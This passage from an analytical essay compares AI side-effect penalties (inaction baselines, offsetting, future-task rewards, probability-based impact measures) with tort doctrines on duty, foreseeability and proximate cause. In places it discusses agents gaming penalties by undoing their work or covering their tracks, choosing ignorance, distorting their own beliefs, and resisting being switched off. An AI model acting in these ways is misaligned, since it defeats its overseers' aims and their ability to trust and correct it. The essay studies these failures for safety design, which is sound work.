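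For an agent that must choose quickly among many actions, the default-action version is easier to use. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, because it may require checking every alternative action and every set of frozen variables, but they expect practical models to be small. Richens and colleagues reply that even their own simple model of drug doses has continuous variables, so nobody could list all the possibilities. Using that model, they found doses that were just as effective as those chosen by the standard method and much less harmful. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) keeps both approaches, defining causal and counterfactual versions of harm in terms of an AI agent's own internal model. Its causal version also needs a baseline decision.

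When agents A and B each release 10 units of waste, neither definition makes A responsible for the dead fish if it is applied to one agent at a time. If A released nothing, its default, B's waste would still kill the fish, so Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm for A. Choosing which causal paths to count does not help, because A's waste does not act through B. Beckers and colleagues' definition counts the two releases together as harming the river's owner, but does not count either release by itself. The designer has to add a rule for dividing joint harm, such as Halpern's shares, or use a baseline in which both agents hold back their waste.

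## Omissions, created risks and undoing one's own effects

An agent can often undo an effect it has already had, which researchers call offsetting. Designers sometimes want this, but it can also defeat the purpose of the task. The baseline determines whether the agent has a reason to offset, and each of the two inaction baselines gives the wrong result in one of two standard examples.

### The vase on the belt and the open door

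The first example comes from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues that introduced the sushi restaurant. A vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and the designer wants it to do that and then stay put.

In the initial inaction baseline, the agent never touches the vase, so the vase breaks. An intact vase is therefore a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. Suppose the agent gets a single reward of 10 points for saving the vase, the episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses 0.2 points for each step at which the vase's state differs from the baseline. An agent that moves the vase to safety at the first step and leaves it there scores 10 − 20 × 0.2 = 6. If it instead collects the reward and soon puts the vase back, so that the vase is broken in both worlds by the fifth step,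 it loses points for only four steps and scores 9.2.

*Worrying about the Vase* quotes an early description by Krakovna, who also called this behaviour "overcompensation" and traced it to penalties that are as large for saving a vase as for breaking one. The incentive arises only if the deviation measure penalises taking the vase off the belt.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back. The agent loses 0.2 for taking the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing means leaving the vase where it is, so the agent loses another 0.2 only if it puts the vase back. It scores 9.8 if it leaves the vase off the belt and 9.6 if it puts it back.

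The second example comes from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). An agent must open the front door of a house to walk to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The designer wants the agent to close the door behind it.

The stepwise baseline fails here, even with the look-ahead that catches delayed effects. When the agent opens the door, the look-ahead projects what would happen if it did nothing afterwards, so the agent is penalized for a broken vase whether or not it later closes the door. One step later, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the baseline includes the broken vase and walking away adds no penalty. Suppose the vase counts for 4 points and closing the door takes an extra step that loses 1. The agent loses 4 points in total if it walks away and 5 if it closes the door, so it walks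 away. Under the initial baseline, the door never opened and the vase survived. The agent then loses 4 points if it walks away and 1 if it closes the door, so it closes the door.

| | Vase on the belt | Open door |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer wants | Leave the vase off the belt | Close the door |
| Initial inaction baseline | Agent puts the vase back | Agent closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | Agent leaves the vase off the belt | Agent leaves the door open |

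### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues recommended the initial baseline and tried to repair its failure on the belt. Their starting point was that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. Nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. In a world without chance events, the extra reward in state $s$ is

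$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{N_i(s)}.$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so a task that takes longer adds less, and an impossible task adds nothing. The parameter $\beta$ sets the weight of future tasks, and $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that.

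By itself, this reward gives the agent a reason to take the sushi from the customer, since any future task involving the sushi requires that nobody eat it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagined a second agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents attempt each future task, and the real one earns its reward only when both have finished. This replaces $N_i(s)$ with the larger of the two agents' step counts. The real agent then gains nothing by preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway. They proved that, in a world without chance events, doing nothing earns the most extra reward.

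In small simulated worlds, the exact version of this method left the sushi alone and avoided the side effects it was tested on. Without the second agent, it interfered with the sushi in every episode. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. In the largest world, it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward. None of these worlds tested offsetting. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the reward depends on the agent's own ability to do later tasks. A robot that moved medicine to a shelf only it could reach might lose very little reward.

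Because the second agent starts from the beginning, the method permits both kinds of offsetting. To stop the agent from returning the vase to the belt, Krakovna and colleagues would change the task reward to reward every state in which the vase is intact. If the agent gets 1 point per step instead of 10 points once, it gets 20 × (1 − 0.2) = 16 points for keeping the vase off the belt and only 3.2 for returning it. They think it is reasonable to expect the designer to specify what the task is meant to achieve.

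Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also make it ignore harmful side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no single finished state and give rewards along the way. And an agent that keeps collecting rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Much like an inaction baseline, tort law distinguishes creating a risk (misfeasance) from failing to reduce a risk that one did not create (nonfeasance). *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) illustrates the distinction with a pedestrian who steps in front of a car. The driver must take reasonable care to avoid a collision, but a bystander who sees the danger has no duty to act.

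Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, people ordinarily owe a duty of care if their conduct creates a risk of physical harm (section 7), but people who have not created a risk owe no duty unless an exception applies (section 37). An expert swimmer with a boat and a rope therefore has no duty to save a drowning stranger. California courts also consider who created the danger, according to decisions quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 450B. Good Samaritan*, a model jury instruction.

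Failing to brake is an omission, but the commentary to section 37 considers the actor's "entire conduct", which includes creating the risk by driving the car. The initial baseline works the same way, but the stepwise baseline doesn't, because a driver who merely failed to brake has no latest action to remove.

The exceptions cover many ordinary situations. Schools must look after their students, and innkeepers must look after their guests. Jailers must protect the public from dangerous prisoners. Someone who undertakes to help must act carefully if others rely on that help. A railway must not carelessly run its trains over a fire hose.

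Abraham and Kendrick argue that the underlying distinction does not hold up. Suppose an intruder gets past a landlord's poor locks and attacks a tenant. For the same conduct, judges have treated the landlord as a bystander with no duty, as someone under a special duty to act, or as someone who ran a building carelessly, depending on the court and the decade. A designer who wants an agent to apply the distinction would have to decide in advance how much of the agent's past counts as part of its conduct.

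### Closing the door and keeping the vase

Under Section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, people whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce that harm, even if the conduct was blameless. In a review for Jotwell, Nora Freeman Engstrom gives the example of a driver whose car suddenly stalls in the road. In another of her examples, Mel lends his car to a neighbour, learns that evening that the brakes are faulty, and says nothing. Mel did nothing wrong by lending the car, but once he learns about the brakes, he has a duty to warn the neighbour.

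The harm must be of a type characteristic of the conduct. If Bill takes Mike to a basketball game and Mike falls down the stairs, Bill has no duty under section 39 to help him, even though Mike would not have fallen if he had stayed at home. Wind blowing through an open door is a much more characteristic risk. The Restatement's definition of physical harm includes damage to property, so damage to the vase counts.

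American courts seldom use the rule. In *The Paradox of Continuing Risk*, Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal (2025) count 31 jurisdictions that have adopted it but find that judges often fail to mention it when it is relevant.

*Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties under the Third Restatement* (Schwartz and Appel, 2011) explains that, under Section 44, a person who takes charge of someone who is in danger and cannot protect themselves must use reasonable care. A rescuer who stops must not leave that person in a "worse position" than before the rescue. Hong Kong law has a similar limit, according to CLIC, a legal information service.

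This limit would not save the vase, which was already heading for the end of the belt when the agent picked it up. Putting it back leaves it no worse off than before the rescue. The comparison is with a world without the rescue, so it has the same flaw as the initial inaction baseline.

The flaw matters for people too. In the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Miller v. Arnal Corp* (1981), a ski patrol prepared to fetch two hikers stranded on a mountain, but the patrol's manager refused to start the chair lift in high winds. One hiker froze to death, and the other, Clint Miller, lost all his toes and the fingers of his right hand. The older Restatement had left open whether a rescuer could be liable for pulling a drowning man halfway to shore and then abandoning him. Miller asked for a ruling that nobody may abandon a rescue in that way, but the court declined.

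The Third Restatement goes further: if the person still appears to be in imminent peril of serious physical harm, the rescuer must also take reasonable care about that peril before stopping. An agent that puts a vase back on the belt creates a new danger rather than just ending a rescue, as would a rescuer who carried a man ashore and threw him back in. The ordinary duty in section 7 should cover such conduct.

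Together, these rules give the right answer in both examples:

| Situation | Would the harm happen if the agent had never acted? | Will it happen if the agent does nothing more? | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has taken the vase off the belt | Yes | No | Do not put it back |
| The agent has opened the door | No | Yes | Close it |
| The agent sees a stranger's vase about to fall | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

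An impact penalty could copy this pattern by charging for any harm that is missing from at least one of the two baselines. Let $H$ be 1 if the harm happens in the actual world and 0 if it does not, and define $H_{\text{initial}}$ and $H_{\text{stepwise}}$ in the same way for the two baselines. The penalty would be

$$\lambda \times \max\{0,\ H - \min(H_{\text{initial}}, H_{\text{stepwise}})\}.$$

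Returning the vase to the belt and leaving the door open would each incur a penalty of λ, while ignoring the stranger's vase would incur none. The look-ahead would have to follow the agent's actual plan. Otherwise the agent would be penalized for the vase when it opened the door, even if it was about to close the door again. Lindner and colleagues recommend this change to the look-ahead for other reasons. Nobody appears to have tested such a penalty.

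### Drawing the line by the task

The legal rules cover undoing one's own effects only when it endangers someone or something. An assistant that books a meeting room and then cancels the booking to restore the baseline has undone its work, but the rules don't apply because the cancellation puts nobody at risk.

Lindner and colleagues propose a test that would catch this. It uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it directly affects. The agent may not interfere with the direct consequences of reaching its goal, but it may undo anything else. The vase survives because the agent took it off the belt, so the agent must leave it alone. Opening the door is a step towards the shop, not a consequence of getting there, so the agent may close it. A meeting in the booked room is a consequence of the booking, so the agent may not cancel.

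But achieving a goal can also have bad consequences. Suppose a user asks a robot to light a fire in the hearth, and a spark lands on the rug. The smouldering rug is a direct consequence of the lit fire, so under a literal reading of the causal test, the robot should leave it alone. Under Section 39, the robot would have to put it out. A designer could combine the two rules by having the agent leave the goal's consequences in place unless they threaten people or property. The agent would then need to know which consequences are harmful as well as which ones its task produced. The causal test also requires a distinct goal, and Lindner and colleagues leave extending it to tasks without one as an open problem.

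### Gaps in the legal rules

Section 44 protects people, so it does not apply to vases. Courts often give property less weight in rescue cases. In *Ann Samolyk v. Dorothy Berthe* (2022), which concerned whether an injured rescuer could sue, the New Jersey Supreme Court declined to give property the same protection as human life. The rule on undertakings fits an agent with a half-finished job better. The older version, as the Arizona court quoted it, covered services needed to protect another's "person or things". An owner who has told a robot to save her vase is probably relying on it and has stopped watching the belt herself.

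It is harder for an agent to recognise which risks it created. Stapleton (2009) criticised drafts of the Third Restatement for assuming that conduct which is a factual cause of harm must also have created a risk of it. An agent that made this assumption would treat Mike's fall as Bill's responsibility, and might spend its time trying to deal with every later event that its actions had altered. To avoid this, an agent needs some idea of which dangers are characteristic of opening doors or lending cars. It also needs a record of what it has done, because the danger may become known only later, as it did with Mel's brakes.

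A warning would have been enough in Mel's case. An agent already at the shop when the wind picks up could likewise message someone in the house. Telling people is often better than quietly restoring the baseline (offsetting), which Lindner and colleagues also describe as an agent covering up its tracks.

### Whether an agent should have a stranger's freedom

In the last row of the table, the agent is free to watch a stranger's vase fall, and under the same formula it could watch a stranger drown. The Arizona court quoted two of the usual reasons for giving people this freedom. It is hard to set a standard of unselfish service, and hard to write a workable rule for cases in which fifty people fail to rescue one. The first reason is weaker for a machine built to serve others, whose designer can choose a standard before anyone is in danger. The second is weaker when one designer runs all fifty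 agents and can decide which should respond.

The best reason not to give an agent a general duty to prevent harm is that it might interfere with people. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. They want the agent to avoid breaking the vase but not to interfere with the person. An agent with a general duty to prevent harm might lock the door or take away everyone's vases, and it would sometimes be wrong about what was harmful.

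A narrow duty to help avoids most of these problems. Vermont's Duty to Aid the Endangered Act requires people to give reasonable help when they know that someone else faces grave physical harm and they can help without danger to themselves. A similar duty for an agent could cover known, serious dangers to people and begin with alerting a human, who then decides what to do. An agent that monitors hospital patients should do more, because its role is closer to an innkeeper's than to a stranger's. No inaction baseline can supply either duty, because the harm also happens if the agent does nothing. The designer has to add the duty to the task reward or impose it as a separate rule.

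## Foreseeability and how far effects are counted

The but-for test by itself makes people responsible for too much. If a man stops a stranger to ask the time and a bus hits the stranger ten minutes later, the accident would not have happened without the question. Courts therefore add a limit called proximate cause, and judges have long argued about whether it should depend on what the defendant could have foreseen. The designer of an agent needs a similar limit, because every action has effects and many of them keep spreading.

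### From direct consequences to foreseeable ones

English judges once thought that foresight mattered only in deciding whether the defendant had been careless. *In re Polemis & Furness, Withy & Co* (1921), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a ship carrying benzine, a petroleum spirit. Stevedores moving the cases knocked a wooden board into the hold, causing a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark, although a falling board might well have done some damage to the ship. The charterers, who were responsible for the stevedores, had to pay for the whole loss, almost £200,000. Lord Justice Scrutton reasoned that a person who acts negligently is liable for all damage directly traceable to the act, expected or not.

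The *Polemis* rule lasted forty years, until the Privy Council, a court in London, decided an appeal from Australia in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. The defendant's employees had spilled furnace oil into a bay in Sydney. The oil fouled the slipways of a nearby dock, then caught fire and did far more damage. The trial judge found that the defendant did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. Under *Polemis* that was no defence, and the Australian judges held the defendant liable.

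The Privy Council reversed the lower courts. Viscount Simonds thought it unjust to hold a person liable for a catastrophe because of slight carelessness whose foreseeable result was trivial. He also thought the *Polemis* rule illogical. Suppose the fire had burned two neighbours' property, and the oil had also dirtied one neighbour's slipway. Under *Polemis*, only that neighbour could claim for the fire. Since 1961, defendants have been liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen.

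Economists have found this limit harder to justify. Grady (2013), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, points out that if negligence law exists to deter carelessness, any limit on liability weakens the deterrent, because people who pay for every consequence take more care. Grady suggests that the limit exists to prevent the collateral damage that liability itself can do. For an AI agent, the corresponding damage is paralysis, because a robot penalized for every consequence of its actions does best by standing still.

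### What need not be foreseeable

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), two years after *The Wagon Mound*, the House of Lords settled how much a defendant has to foresee. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended during a tea break, covered by a canvas tent and surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle took a lamp into the tent and explored the hole. After they climbed out, the younger boy tripped over the lamp and it fell in. Some paraffin escaped, vaporised and exploded, sending flames 30 feet into the air. The boy fell into the hole and was severely burned.

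The Scottish judges accepted that a child playing with a lamp might burn himself, but the boy lost because the experts agreed that no one would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed his appeal. Lord Guest said that an explosion is only one way in which paraffin can burn someone. Lord Jenkins pointed out that the Scottish judges' view would let a boy claim if he tipped burning paraffin over himself but not if his lamp exploded in his face. Lord Reid added that a defendant is liable even if the burns are much worse than anyone would have expected, and escapes liability only if the damage differs in kind from what was foreseeable.

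An American case with stranger facts came out the same way. According to Abnormal Use's *The Flaming Rat Case*, a machinist named Daniels was cleaning a machine with gasoline in an 8-by-10-foot room that also had a gas heater with a pilot light. Gasoline probably dripped onto a rat inside the machine, according to Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire*, and the rat ran towards the heater, setting off the explosion that killed Daniels. His family won at trial, and in 1949 the Supreme Court of Mississippi upheld the verdict against his employer. Gasoline fumes near an open flame are an obvious danger, even though nobody could have predicted the rat.

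The rule about extent is called the eggshell-skull rule. Harvard's *Proximate Cause*, a set of readings for law students, describes it as an exception to foreseeability: once the claimant proves that the defendant caused some injury, the defendant pays for all of it, even if an unusual physical condition made it far worse. An agent can follow this rule by averaging harm over the people it might injure. Suppose a robot's shove bruises 999 people in 1,000, which counts as 1 point of harm each, and kills the other, which counts as 10,000. A penalty based on the typical person would be 1 point per shove, but the average harm is about 11 points. The robot should expect to lose that much per shove, even though it can't tell who is unusually vulnerable.

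Foresight also limits who can claim. In *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad*, a 1928 New York case that Grady retells, two railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged the parcel he was carrying. The parcel contained fireworks, which exploded and knocked over some scales many feet away, injuring Mrs Palsgraf. Justice Cardozo, for the majority, ruled against her. The guards may have been careless towards the man with the parcel, but they had no reason to expect harm to her, so they had not breached any duty to her.

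Whether anyone besides the passenger can claim compensation afterwards matters less to an agent than to a claimant. An agent that adds up the risks to everyone on the platform already has a reason not to push the passenger, because pushing him would put him in danger.

### The risk test

American law now has a version of the foreseeability limit in section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts. As *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010) explains, this section makes people liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct tortious. In the standard illustration, an adult hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The adult is not liable for the broken toe, because handing over the gun was careless only in that the child might have shot someone, not because the gun was heavy.

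Iowa adopted this test in 2009. Iowa State University's *Iowa Supreme Court Adopts “Risk Standard” For Determining Proximate Cause* explains that the jury considers the harms that the defendant's conduct risked, then decides whether the claimant's injury resulted from any of them. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2022) treats this as a policy decision about whether the law should hold the defendant responsible.

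The risk test is poorly suited to an impact penalty. A jury can list the relevant risks because it has already decided that the conduct was careless and why, but the penalty applies to every deviation, careless or not. There is also little reason to want the test. Handing a child a heavy gun makes a broken toe more likely, and an agent deciding whether to do it should count that injury as well as a shooting. Courts exclude the broken toe partly out of fairness to the defendant, to keep liability in proportion to fault.

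### How generally to describe the harm

The main objection to all these rules is that whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how generally one describes it. In *Polemis*, damage to the ship was foreseeable, but damage by fire was not. A claimant can nearly always describe the harm broadly enough to make it foreseeable, and a defendant narrowly enough to make it unforeseeable.

The Court of Appeal's *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963) came nine months after *Hughes* and reached the opposite result. A factory hardened metal parts in a bath of molten sodium cyanide at 800°C. A workman accidentally knocked the bath's asbestos-cement cover into the liquid. Nobody thought this dangerous, and two men moved closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned the people standing nearby, including Doughty, who had come to deliver a message. Later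 experiments showed that at such temperatures the cover gave off water, which turned to steam.

Everyone knew that a falling object could splash the liquid, so Doughty's lawyer argued that the eruption was just a bigger splash. The judges held that it was a different kind of accident. Lord Pearce, who sat in both cases, had called the explosion in *Hughes* "but a variant of the foreseeable", but he thought it "quite unrealistic" to describe the eruption in *Doughty* as a variant of splashing.

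| Case | Broad description | Narrow description | Which the judges used |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wagon Mound* | Damage from spilled oil | Damage by fire | Narrow, and the dock owners lost in negligence |
| *Hughes* | Burns from a lamp | Burns from an explosion | Broad, and the boy won |
| Flaming rat | Fumes exploding near a flame | A burning rat setting off the fumes | Broad, and the family won |
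| *Doughty* | Burns from liquid leaving the bath | Burns from a chemical eruption | Narrow, and the workman lost |

There were reasons for the decision in *Doughty*. A splash would have reached only about a foot from the bath, so precautions against splashing would have protected few people from an eruption. Given what people knew then, the factory could also have dipped the cover in the liquid on purpose without being considered careless. These reasons support describing a splash and an eruption as different kinds of harm, but they do not follow from the meaning of the word "kind".

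The risk test has the same weakness, because its result depends on how the risk is described. In a case before the Iowa Court of Appeals (2011), parents sued a school bus company after their thirteen-year-old daughter got off the bus at the wrong stop and was murdered by a man. The murder falls within the risk if the risk is that a child alone in the wrong place will come to harm, but not if the risk is that she will get lost. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects that when AI agents injure people, plaintiffs will likewise describe the risk in general terms and developers will point to the particular chain of events.

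### Comparing probabilities instead of histories

The problem of remote consequences is extreme for an agent's designer. In Naiff and Goel's example, someone lifts a finger and disturbs the air, which eventually changes the weather. The weather delays a couple by a few seconds, so they conceive a different child, and the whole future is different after that. Lindner and colleagues point out that the usual inaction baselines are single histories, which in a chaotic environment will soon differ greatly from the actual history.

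Suppose a robot takes one step, and the chance of a storm in a certain town next month is 2% whether or not it does. The step still affects which storms happen, so storms in the actual world are effectively independent of storms in the baseline, where the robot stands still. The chance of a storm in the actual world but not in the baseline is 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96%. If the robot instead spills petrol and raises the chance of a fire from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of a fire in the actual world but not in the baseline is about 1%. A penalty that compares one actual history with one baseline history is therefore about twice as large, on average, for the storm as for the fire. Because every action disturbs the weather, the robot can avoid the storm penalty only by standing still.

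Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose comparing probabilities instead. They divide the possible worlds into cells, where two worlds belong to the same cell if they agree on a long list of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest change that the AI makes to the probability of any cell *w*:

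$$R = \max_w \big|\,P(w \mid \text{AI switched on}) - P(w \mid \text{AI never switched on})\,\big|.$$

With one variable for storms or fires, the two methods give these results:

| | Chance in the baseline | Chance after the action | Average charge from single histories | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm after a step | 2% | 2% | 1.96 points | 0 |
| Fire after a petrol spill | 0.1% | 1% | About 1 point | 0.9 points |

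Their example is an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly as a result, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed the outcome, but nobody could have predicted which way, so it should count as low impact. Lindner and colleagues recommend a similar comparison that averages over every disturbance the agent did not cause, though in 2021 they knew of no one who had implemented it.

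The court drew the same distinction in *Berry v Borough of Sugar Notch*, an American case from 1899 that Grady discusses. A man was driving a tram too fast when one of the borough's trees fell on it. At a lower speed the tram would have been somewhere else, so his speeding was a but-for cause of the accident. But judged in advance, speeding did not change the chance that a tree would hit the tram. The injury was a coincidence, so his speeding did not defeat his claim.

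Comparing probabilities can also miss harm to individuals. The two treatments in Richens and colleagues' example both cut the death rate to 20%, so comparing probabilities can't distinguish them, even though one kills some patients who would have survived without it. Only comparing the same patient's histories with and without the treatment shows this. Courts compare histories in the but-for test and consider the chances beforehand when judging foreseeability. A designer could likewise compare histories for effects the agent can trace, such as a drug's effect on a patient, and probabilities for effects that depend on a chaotic process.

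The level of description matters as much in the formula as it does in court. If the only variable is whether there is a fire, the petrol spill scores 0.9 points. Suppose the designer adds an irrelevant variable with 100 equally likely values, such as the last two digits of a share price. Each cell splits into 100 smaller ones, and the largest change falls to 0.009 points. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, because more variables make it harder for an AI to gain power without disturbing any of them. But with this formula, each extra variable can also lower the score of a simple harm, much as a narrow description helps a defendant.

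They say that softer versions of the formula could also work. One option, called total variation, is to add up the changes across all the cells and halve the total. The spill then scores 0.9 points however many irrelevant variables the designer adds. But this measure has the opposite problem if the variables are too fine. If one of them records the exact position of a cup, moving the cup by a centimetre makes the old position impossible and the new one certain, which scores 100 points, over a hundred times as much as the spill. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, and nuisance law helps more with that decision than foreseeability does.

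Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring how hard an effect would be to detect later. If no trace remains of a person who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact. Their measure is the share of all facts about a future time that an ideal observer would need before concluding that the AI had been active. This works well for chaotic effects but is a poor guide to harm, because someone who poisoned a friendless Londoner and left no trace would also have had a low impact by this measure.

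### Whose foresight counts

In Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, the AI calculates its own penalty from its own probability estimates, which depend on what it knows. They note that if the AI has trouble predicting something, the two probabilities will probably be closer together, and they consider this useful because it separates small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. It also means that ignorance lowers the penalty. An agent that does not know petrol is flammable will estimate the chance of a fire at 0.1% with or without the spill, so it will expect no penalty.

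Even an agent with sensible estimates can gain from not learning what its actions will do. Suppose a boiler has a 10% chance of overheating, and an agent could finish its task faster by opening an unlabelled valve. Opening it will either raise the chance to 20% or cut it to zero, and the agent thinks these equally likely. Its estimate after opening the valve is still 10%, so the penalty is zero. If it read the manual first, it might learn that the valve was dangerous and have to choose between a penalty and the slower method, so it does better not to read the manual.

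Tort law applies an objective standard here, so Menlove's poor judgment about his haystack was no excuse. A reasonable person would read the manual. The possible effects cancel out in the arithmetic for both the valve and the apricots, but the agent could easily have found out what the valve does, whereas reasonable care would not have revealed how a breakfast would affect an election.

Rane quotes the first Restatement, which exempted children and the insane from the objective standard of the reasonable man. But American courts generally hold a child to the adult standard when the child does something dangerous that adults normally do, such as driving a car. By the same reasoning, a new agent that handles medicines or money should get no allowance for its immaturity.

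To apply an objective standard, the designer needs estimates that do not come solely from the agent, perhaps from a separate model that has learned what people know about petrol and boilers. This would also help with a problem that Naiff and Goel raise. An agent that calculates its own penalty has an incentive to distort its beliefs about the world so that its actions seem harmless. Armstrong and Levinstein share this concern and note that an AI might alter the inputs to its probability estimates without changing the estimates directly.

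A standard based only on a reasonable human's foresight would instead penalize too little. An agent might predict well enough to know that the apricots at breakfast will get Alice elected. A reasonable human would see no connection between the breakfast and the election, so the agent could choose the winner without penalty.

Tort law can hold people liable for unusual or indirect harm if they foresaw it. In *Sharp v Powell*, an 1872 case that the Privy Council discussed in *The Wagon Mound*, the defendant's employee washed a van in the street during a severe frost. The water ran down the gutter to a blocked grating, spread across the road and froze, and a horse slipped on the ice and broke its leg. The employer was not liable, because nothing showed that he knew the grating was blocked. Chief Justice Bovill said the result would differ for someone who knew, or had reasonable means of knowing,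 that an unusual consequence was likely. The Privy Council agreed that a person who actually foresaw the damage should not escape liability because it was indirect. Section 12 of the Restatement (Third) similarly makes knowledge or skill beyond most people's relevant to whether a person took reasonable care.

These rules suggest measuring the change in probability as

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, K) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{baseline}, K),$$

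where *K* contains everything the agent knows and everything a reasonable person in its position would know or find out. The boiler manual belongs in *K*, and so does any secret knowledge about apricots. In *The Wagon Mound*, the fact that furnace oil can burn on water did not.

Pooling the agent's knowledge with a reasonable person's works better than taking the larger of their separate estimates. Suppose a robot has tested a liquid that smells of petrol and knows it won't burn. A person who relied on the smell would expect a fire, but a reasonable person who also knew the test result would not. The pooled estimate lets the robot continue working.

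The main practical difficulty is finding out what the agent knows. Naiff and Goel warn that a designer who gradually lowers the penalty's weight to find a safe setting may misjudge it because the agent knows of long-term effects that the designer can't foresee. They connect this to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when its developers can't check independently. Courts also struggle to determine what a defendant knew, but they have witnesses, letters and a general sense of how people think.

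Better prediction also makes more effects count, including ones that nobody minds. Naiff and Goel repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, this effect would be far larger than killing everyone on Earth. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that if an AI can predict some lasting effect of anything it does, there may be no penalty weight that lets it act safely. A foreseeability test excludes only the effects that no one could predict, so predictable but harmless ones still count. It also doesn't settle how heavily to penalize a small chance of a great harm.

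### Predicting what an AI agent will do

It is easier to foresee that spilled petrol may burn than that a robot will spill it. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) argues that people can't predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct. They understand one another's behaviour well because they share a biology, many experiences and often a culture, and they apply the same habits to AI systems, which developers train to sound human. But an AI system's behaviour results from its training data, architecture, objective and internal weights, and even its creators often can't say why it did something. If they ask the system, it may give a persuasive explanation that has little to do with the real cause.

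Developers are best placed to foresee the harm but currently have the least incentive to look for it. Rane proposes judging each party by how responsibly it acted on what it knew about the system, and would also require developers to test their systems and publish the results. This second requirement is essential because a rule that considered only what developers already knew would give them a reason to avoid testing, just as the agent in the boiler example had a reason not to open the manual.

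The designer of a penalty can therefore use common sense to fill only part of *K*. A reasonable person's knowledge is a good guide to how petrol and boilers behave, but a poor guide to what the agent will do next. When the harm depends on the agent's later actions, the designer also has to predict those actions, and these predictions have to come from testing the agent.

Abungu argues that advanced AI is unpredictable because of developers' choices, not inherently. Developers often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making a system that people can understand and predict, and in Abungu's view they should not escape liability because their own design surprised them. Abungu would therefore have American courts relax the foreseeability test when deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care. Courts would accept as foreseeable that an autonomous agent may physically injure someone through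 misalignment, malfunction or misuse, and would examine foreseeability in detail only when deciding breach and proximate cause.

In one of Abungu's examples, an agent that controls a home's appliances turns on the electric stove while the resident is asleep. Something nearby catches fire, and the resident is burned. Perhaps nobody could have predicted why the agent would do this, but it is easy to foresee that an agent with control of a stove might start a fire.

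An agent can use the same shortcut when it predicts the effects of its actions. It only needs to know that unattended stoves cause fires. It doesn't have to imagine the tea towel that someone left by the hob, just as the workmen in Edinburgh didn't have to imagine exploding paraffin vapour. But the category has to be narrow enough to help the agent choose between actions. The agent can avoid "fire from an unattended stove" by leaving the stove off, whereas "someone may get hurt" is true of almost anything it might do.

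## Intervening acts and harm done through others

Many actions lead to harm only because someone else then makes a choice. Suppose a robot moves a vase from a high shelf to a low table, and a visitor picks it up and throws it at the wall. Moving the vase was a but-for cause of the damage, because the visitor could not have reached it on the shelf. The visitor's throw is an intervening act, and a court would have to decide whether it relieves the first actor of responsibility.

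H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959) is the classic account of how people ordinarily trace a harm back to its cause. In one of its examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken. The flames are about to die out when a second man, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Most people would say that the second man caused the forest fire. Hart and Honoré concluded that people usually stop at a free, deliberate and informed act by someone who intended the result. The first actor remains responsible if the later act was done under threat (not free), by reflex (not deliberate), or in ignorance (not informed), as when a nurse gives a patient poison from a mislabelled bottle.

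English lawyers once applied this idea strictly. The Court of Appeal judgment in *Dorset Yacht Company Ltd v Home Office*, as reported on vLex, gives the example of a warder who forgets to lock a cell, so that a prisoner escapes and breaks into a nearby house. Lawyers would once have said that the prisoner's own act broke the chain of causation.

### When the first actor stays responsible

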